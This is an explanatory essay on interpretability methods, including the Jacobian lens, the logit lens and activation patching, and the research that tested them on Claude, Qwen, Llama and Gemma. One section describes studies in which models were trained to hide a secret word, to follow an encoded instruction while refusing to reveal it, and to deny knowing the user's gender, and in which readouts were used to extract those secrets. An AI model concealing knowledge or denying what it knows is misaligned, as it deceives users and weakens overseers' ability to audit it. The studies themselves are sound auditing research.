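The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the last hidden state per unit of change in one coordinate of the earlier one. The lens uses its average over positions and texts, and applies that average to the whole hidden state:

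$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\; j \ge i,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\right], \qquad z = \mathrm{LN}(J_l h)\, W_U$$

To see how this relates to the logit lens, consider a single position with two layers left. Each layer returns its input plus something it computes from that input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix $I$ plus the derivative of the computed part, $D_1$ or $D_2$. By the chain rule, the two layers together give

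$$(I + D_2)(I + D_1) = I + D_1 + D_2 + D_2 D_1$$

If both derivatives are zero, only $I$ remains. With $J_l = I$, the formula for $z$ is exactly the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens still leaves out part of what later layers do. If a later layer adds the same vector in every text, that vector has a derivative of zero, so it never enters $J_l$. The tuned lens would learn it as part of $b_l$.

Averaging over many texts separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the direction for "spider" should make "8" more likely. Across many texts, its most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "spider".

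The average over later positions matters because a model often computes information long before using it to predict a token. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model may already retrieve basketball at " Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though the lens outperformed the other two with only 10 texts. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this model, they computed the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last layer's, because the last layer sometimes added noise to the lists.

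### Readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lists of nearest tokens are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. From about 38% of the way through the model, they contain words that fit the text, including some that appear in neither the input nor the output. From about 92%, they switch to the next token.

In one test, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At "ook", a token in "crookedly", the lists of nearest tokens included "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the last layers, the next token in the sentence, "edly", ranked first instead. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lists at the same position went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" across the layers.

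The lens also gives a measure of how far the coordinates have moved. Apart from the normalization, the score of token $t$ is

$$(J_l h) \cdot w_t = h \cdot (J_l^{\top} w_t)$$

so the lens compares the hidden state with a vector $J_l^{\top} w_t$ for each token. If the layer used the coordinates of the output table, this vector would point in the same direction as $w_t$. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between the two was close to zero in the first third of the layers, climbed to about 0.7 at around 58% of the depth, and approached 1 at the end. The later layers therefore largely share the output table's coordinates, which explains why the logit lens works there.

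The low cosine in the early layers is harder to interpret. The lens vectors at those depths all lie in a small part of the space, and the lists they produce are noise, so the average Jacobian may not work well that far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues do not settle whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to find it.

An experiment that doesn't use a lens suggests that the model does change at about this depth. The researchers replaced a country name's embedding with a mixture of two, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$, and tracked the hidden state as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country's version to the other's. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one version and then switched abruptly to the other at some value of $\alpha$. The early layers therefore preserve the proportions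 of the mixture, but they could also do so in coordinates rotated from those of the embedding matrix.

The noise in early layers is weak evidence about $W_E$, because the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all use $W_U$. Only a comparison with input embeddings directly tests for the current token, whose embedding starts the residual stream. The nearest-token readout may therefore work in precisely the layers where the Jacobian lens returns noise.

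### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses the words in these lists, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them inside the hidden state. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", its pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the hidden state's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger} h$. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors alone:

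$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this changed the answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has. On 50 questions of this kind, in which the model has to infer an unstated fact first, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

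Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Combinations of up to about 25 lens vectors, the number typically active at once, never explained more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unstated fact without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that imply it. They then split this vector into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when they held the relevant lens coordinates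 at their original values.

A word in the list may still be irrelevant to the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lists whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several other limits. The lens outputs only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists made no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens.

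### Results on other models

Anthropic also published comments on its paper, including some by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the work using Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, and computed the lens from 25 texts.

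| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Distinct bands of layers | Visible, but less clean |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Working across languages | Replicated, including the swaps |
| Reading misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the final answer worked better |
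| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The result for two-step questions weakens the case most. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unstated fact worked earlier than swapping the answer, which was the evidence that the model used that fact. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, so a vector for "France" may have worked only because it resembled the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two, and thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. He still finds the main claim convincing, but for now the best evidence for it comes from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

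A list also depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and its lists for ambiguous sentences contained tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". An English-language vocabulary might have no equivalent tokens. Pushing hidden states away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognize puns and wordplay. However, Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and the team had picked prompts where the tokens were prominent.

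*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector to the hidden states about halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the 300 words tested. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of words at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer. The lens also predicted the effects on the other words fairly well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 after shuffling the words. The average Jacobian is therefore a usable approximation in many models. But the lens derives each vector from its effect on a word's score, so the fact that adding it works doesn't show that hidden states normally contain that vector.

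The least favourable result for the Jacobian lens comes from an informal test on GPT-2 small and medium, where it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in small and 22 of 23 in medium. More data and different settings didn't reverse this. By itself, the result fits the original paper, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in most layers of Sonnet 4.5. They regard this as a sign that it doesn't skip ahead to the output.

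That answer doesn't cover the second half of the GPT-2 test, in which the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. Its averaging over later positions might have been expected to help there. But the test didn't measure how well the lens recovers unstated facts, which is where it did best on Claude, and models this small may not infer many such facts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

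### Whether a fitted map adds something of its own

When a readout has millions of fitted parameters, a word it lists may come from the fit rather than the hidden state. The same concern applies to the linear map that Brunner and colleagues used to recover most of BERT's input tokens. The tuned lens provides a clear example. When a question required Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects early which kind of word will come and then fills in the most likely one.

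A small example shows why a trained map behaves like this while a derivative needn't. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, which are always equal in the training texts, and the output is $2b$. The maps $a + b$ and $2b$ both fit those texts perfectly, so training could produce either. The derivatives are 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. For a new hidden state with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the map $a + b$ predicts 1, while the derivatives correctly give 0. Nanda argues more generally that a trained map picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, while the Jacobian measures the effect of having slightly more of it.

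Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Without the constant $b_l$, the tuned lens gave almost the same output there as the logit lens, so its better predictions came almost entirely from $b_l$, which is the same for every text. The near-identity matrix doesn't show that the early layers share the output table's coordinates, since a matrix that starts at the identity will stay close to it if training finds nothing better.

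The Jacobian lens has its own biases. Its matrix comes from the weights of all the later layers, so its token lists can reflect what those layers usually do with a direction as well as what the direction represents at the current layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites work showing that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across texts. The lens can also miss effects that need a large change in the hidden state, because a neuron that responds only above a threshold has a derivative of zero below it.

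Computing a cosine between a hidden state and a row of $W_E$ without a fitted map assumes that the layers in between have left the coordinates unchanged. This is equivalent to using the identity as the map, and the rotated model shows that the identity can be wrong. LatentLens compares hidden states with other hidden states, which avoids the embedding matrix but still assumes that both sets of vectors use the same coordinates.

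The identity map cannot be tuned to make the lists look good, so a readable list from $W_E$ is somewhat more persuasive than one from a trained map, provided it also passes the checks for hubs and chance matches. An unreadable list is much weaker evidence, because the hidden state may hold the information in other coordinates. With a trained map, failure is the stronger evidence, since it suggests that the information is missing or hard to reach. A success is convincing only with a control, such as training the same kind of map on arbitrary labels.

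The four readouts also answer different questions. Ignoring normalization, each compares the hidden state with one vector per token:

| Readout | Vector for token $t$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-token readout | $e_t$ | Which input token does the hidden state resemble? |
| Logit lens | $w_t$ | What would the model predict here if the remaining layers added nothing? |
| Tuned lens | $A_l^{\top} w_t$, plus a constant score | What will the model probably predict here, given hidden states like this one? |
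| Jacobian lens | $J_l^{\top} w_t$ | Which words does this hidden state tend to make the model say, now or later? |

A hidden state at the token " Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" could be closest to " Jordan" in $W_E$, decode to " plays" under the logit and tuned lenses, and decode to "basketball" under the Jacobian lens. All of these readings could be correct.

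## When a nearby token is evidence of what the model computes

If "doctor" is at the top of a list of nearest tokens, this could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The hidden state resembles the row for "doctor" more than it resembles other rows.
2. The component along that row carries the meaning "doctor", so it is large when the text concerns a doctor and small when it doesn't.
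3. Later layers use this component, so changing it changes the output in a fitting way.
4. The list describes the whole hidden state.

Looking up the nearest tokens shows only that a hidden state resembles them. Researchers have to compare many texts to show that a component of the state carries a token's meaning, and they have to change that component to show that the model uses it. The list of nearest tokens almost never describes the whole state, as a small calculation shows.

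### A top token that no layer wrote

Suppose the layers have added two token vectors, $a$ and $b$, to the residual stream. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The rest of the hidden state, $u$, has length 7 and is at right angles to every token vector in the example:

$$h = a + b + u, \qquad \lVert h \rVert^2 = 1 + 1 + 49 = 51$$

The cosine of $h$ with $a$ is $1/\sqrt{51}$, or 0.14, and the same goes for $b$. Together the two tokens account for 2/51 of the squared length, about 4%. Now add a third token to the vocabulary, with a vector $c = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ that lies midway between the other two:

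$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{51}} \approx 0.20$$

The token $c$ is the nearest to the hidden state, although no layer added it. If $a$ stands for "cat" and $b$ for "dog", $c$ might be "pets". In the smallest GPT-2, chance alone can produce a cosine of about 0.17, and of the three tokens only "pets" would stand out above that level.

A token outranks $a$ and $b$ whenever its cosines with them add up to more than 1, so it doesn't have to lie exactly midway between them. This condition is easier to meet with more components. If the hidden state contains four token vectors at right angles to one another, a token can outrank them all with a cosine just above 0.25 with each. A general word can therefore outrank all the specific words that the state contains.

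Since $a + b = \sqrt{2}\,c$, a model that wrote both "cat" and "dog" would have exactly the same hidden state as one that wrote only "pets" with strength $\sqrt{2}$. Neither a readout nor the later layers can distinguish the two cases from this vector alone. Telling them apart requires looking at what each layer added or comparing other texts. If "cat" often appears without "dog", and "dog" without "cat", they are probably separate pieces of content.

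Concepts without their own token raise a similar problem. The direction for Diana, Princess of Wales, might have a cosine of 0.3 with each of "princess", "Wales" and "royal". A nearest-token list with these three words could come from that one concept or from three unrelated components. Concepts without their own token are probably common, given how well Llama2-7B could use hidden states as new vocabulary entries.

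It's also wrong to add up the squared cosines of the listed tokens to measure how much of the state they cover. For $a$, $b$ and $c$, the total is 8%, twice the true figure, because $c$ is a linear combination of $a$ and $b$.

A small share can still matter, as it did when swapping Jacobian lens vectors changed Claude's answers. The other 96% could also contain information that no token represents but that later layers use.

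### English words on the way from French to Chinese

The best-known dispute over how to interpret such lists is whether language models work in English internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. Two other tasks were to repeat a word and to fill a gap in a sentence.

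For Chinese, the researchers chose 139 words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They could then read off the probabilities of both versions at the last position of the prompt, layer by layer. These are the results for translation into Chinese with the largest model, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | Spread of the distribution | Token energy | Language with the higher probability |
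|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

A spread of 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. Token energy measures how close the hidden state is to the output vectors as a whole, relative to how close those vectors are to one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} \cos^2(h, w_t)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(w_s, w_t)}$$

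Token energy is low in the middle layers, so most of the hidden state points in directions that have little effect on the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers work with concepts shared across languages, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because so much of the training data was English. They don't conclude that Llama 2 translates into English first.

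Northeastern University's interpretability course page, *Week 1*, raises two other possible explanations. The output matrix, also trained mostly on English, might give higher scores to English tokens for almost any vector, or the pattern might result from how the tokenizer splits words. The page also notes that the logit lens doesn't show whether the model uses the English words.

The hidden state must contain something about flowers, because a general preference for English alone wouldn't make the model select "flower" over thousands of other English words. But once it does, a slight bias toward English could be enough to put "flower" ahead of "花". In the largest model, normalized hidden states have a length of about 90 and output vectors a length of about 1.5. Ignoring the learned gain, a logit is about 138 times the cosine of the angle between them. A lead of 0.05 in cosine makes one token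 about a thousand times as probable as another. The plots of English and Chinese probabilities therefore make a small difference in angle look like a complete change of language.

Some evidence also supports the tokenizer explanation. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose together with that of its English version, whereas in French, German and Russian the English version rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

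*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that the English phase differs between models. It applied the logit lens to the first token of each model's written reasoning, and Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. The paper calls this kind of evidence suggestive rather than causal.

### Moving hidden states between languages

Activation patching provides causal evidence. Like Patchscopes, it inserts a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a version that Dumas and colleagues developed for translation. It takes a hidden state from a prompt that asks for the English word for "molino" (mill) and inserts it into a prompt about another word. If the model stores concept and language separately, it can then output the word for "mill" in the second prompt's language. Dumas and colleagues concluded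 that the concepts don't depend on the language.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find out when each kind of information becomes available. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state at the last prompt position from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of a different sentence. The table shows how much closer this moved the output of Gemma-3-4B to the correct English translation, on a 100-point scale of character overlap:

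| Source of the hidden state | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, the copied state makes the model write in English, but the content of the source sentence only starts to affect the output at layer 17. A reading test with four possible answers showed a change at the same layer. Copying the state from a correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a state from a different question never did much better than the 25% expected by chance.

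Other target languages took effect less often, mostly at layers 22 to 24. Copying switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%. The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with English first, then content, then other languages, though the changes in Llama were more gradual.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default to English. However, all the runs that supplied hidden states for the English test were translations into English. The test therefore shows that the model can pick up "write in English" from a layer-16 state, but not that a translation from French to Chinese passes through English. The result does fit a state with separate parts for a concept and a general push towards English better than it fits a state that contains a finished English word.

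Their study also shows that the readable components of a hidden state may not control the model's output. They used sparse autoencoders, trained networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Gemma's layer 24 or 25, the top 50 dictionary directions accounted for 91 to 95% of the difference between runs in closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish. Yet even copying the whole hidden state switched the language in only 6 to 7% of cases, compared with 0 to 3% without copying. At the depth where the English switch occurred, copying whole states turned 76 to 97% of outputs into English, but adding or removing the dictionary directions linked to the languages had no effect.

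The model may still use the distinction between Norwegian and Swedish despite the failure at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer changed only one position, and others may have carried the same information.

None of these experiments shows that Llama 2 first finds "flower" and then translates it. To test that, one could replace only the component for "flower" with the one for "river" and see whether the output changed to the Chinese word for "river". The swaps with the Jacobian lens come closest to this test, and Nanda's team repeated them across languages on Qwen.

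### Models trained to keep a secret

The English dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody knows the correct description of a middle-layer state. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version had its own secret noun, such as "smile", and learned to give hints about it without writing it. The noun didn't occur in the training data, so the model had to work it out from the hints.

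The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole response, and left out the tokens that the model had written. They did this for ten prompts per model:

| Method | Correct responses | Models with at least one correct response in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, top token | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top direction | 12% | 35% |
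| Sparse autoencoder, top five directions | 35% | 55% |
| Another language model that reads the hints | 54.5% | 95% |

These models all had to use their word to give good hints, but it ranked first in the logit lens in only about one response in six. A word's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it. Guessing the word from the hints alone was more likely to succeed than using the logit lens, although Cywiński and colleagues expect that advantage to disappear for models that hide something more complicated.

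A follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tested the nearest-token readout and added two other kinds of secret. One model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but refused to reveal what the instruction meant. Others, based on Gemma, gave advice suited to a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

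A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without a list of tokens from a middle layer. Its scores are averages. For the instruction, the score is how similar the best of five guesses is to the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Information for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42% | 24 | 52% |
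| Exchange and logit lens tokens | 84% | 19 | 68% |
| Exchange and nearest tokens | 85% | 49 | 56% |
| Exchange and nearest tokens from the original model | 30% | 27 | 49% |

The last row is the control, which uses lists from the model before it learned the secret. These lists mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from what the training had added. For the secret word, the auditor did worse with these lists than with no list, because it relied on irrelevant tokens.

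The nearest-token readout did much better than the logit lens on the encoded instruction. The researchers took hidden states from the positions of the code itself, where the predicted next token is likely to be more code, so comparing those states with the embedding matrix is better suited to finding what the code means. For the user's gender, however, the nearest tokens sometimes included words for both men and women, which misled the auditor.

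These figures don't measure how often the secret was the nearest token. For the secret word, the auditor received 100 tokens and could check them against the hints. When the prompts asked for the word directly, the exchange contained no hints, and nearest tokens raised the success rate only from 1.1% to 2.8%. A model can refuse such a request without using the word, so the hidden states may not have contained it then.

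The training can also make a secret too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the models for the secret word and the user's gender only on conversations about the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. The readouts then worked unrealistically well on the word, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Secrets that a model learns in ordinary training may be harder to find.

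Words related to a secret word can appear even when the secret word itself doesn't. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's outputs before and after such training to find tokens that became more likely. For the secret word "smile", these tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". Someone who didn't know the answer might well have guessed that the secret was about photography.

### What later layers read from a vector

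A token's rank doesn't show how much it matters for the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for experiments on hidden states, the hidden state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Inserting this state into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The second prompt has to be completed with a city, so the later layers use the information about Paris and not the top token, "France".

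However, the experiment replaces the whole vector, as Patchscopes does, so the later layers may have derived the city from something other than the component along the row for "Paris".

In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) try to measure what later layers add in this way. They study single directions from sparse autoencoders rather than whole hidden states. Like the Jacobian lens, their method uses derivatives to include the later layers' responses to a direction, which the logit lens leaves out. A second version works backwards through the earlier layers to find the input tokens that activate a direction.

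To test the lists, Lee and colleagues collected the tokens that activated each direction most strongly in real text, and the 25 tokens whose rank rose most when they strengthened it. The table shows how many of these were among the 25 tokens that each method listed:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating tokens, direct comparison with $W_E$ | 7.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
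| Activating tokens, Query Lens | 39.3% | 21.8% | 14.1% | 21.7% |
| Promoted tokens, logit lens | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Promoted tokens, Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

Comparing a direction directly with the embedding matrix identified very few of the tokens that activate it. Including the layers in between helped a lot on the input side but only a little on the output side. Even the best lists missed most of the tokens, especially for directions far from the input or output.

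The tokens that activate a direction can also differ from the tokens it promotes. In GPT-2, the Query Lens list of activating tokens contained only 2% of the tokens that the same directions promoted. A vector can therefore turn one kind of input into a very different kind of output, and a single list of neighbours can't describe both.

Lee and colleagues propose that each later layer reads a vector only through its own small set of directions. In the example with "cat" and "dog", a layer might then read only $u$, not either token. Their evidence is weaker than the results in the table. They fitted matrices that predict a later layer's response from the vector it receives, and found that matrices for the same later layer had similar column spaces. But the column space contains the responses. A test of what a layer reads should compare row spaces, because the row space determines which parts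 of the incoming vector affect the response.

### What a sound report contains

A good example may be an isolated case. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens. One student gave the model a series of pairs such as "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:", and found that "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers before the model predicted "co", probably for "copilot". The result is intriguing, but the student wasn't sure how to draw general conclusions from it.

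Researchers should therefore sample positions at random from a stated collection of texts and count the failures too. With 400 positions, a percentage is accurate to within about five points. They should choose the layer and the list length beforehand or on separate data, as Cywiński and colleagues did.

For each position, the report should state the rank and cosine of the expected token as well as the top tokens. "Paris" at rank three is a very different result from "Paris" at rank 3,000, but both would count as failures if only the top tokens were recorded. If several words would be correct, the scoring has to allow for them. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), for example, adds up the probabilities of synonyms and ignores values below 0.1 to reduce false matches.

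The baseline should come from applying the same procedure to cases where the answer ought to be absent. Depending on the question, these could be other texts, other words of similar frequency, or the same model before it was trained on a secret.

To claim that the model uses the token, a researcher has to change the hidden state's component along that token's direction without changing the rest. Ideally, the researcher predicts the new output in advance, because almost any large change will alter the output somehow. A change of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disrupting the hidden state in general.

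Even a successful intervention can be misread if the hidden state is a mixture. In the example above, removing the component along "pets" removes both "cat" and "dog" completely, so it would affect any answer that depended on either. That effect could be mistaken for proof that the model was using "pets". Removing only "cat" is a better test. If the model then fails on questions about the cat but still answers those about the dog, it was using two separate components.
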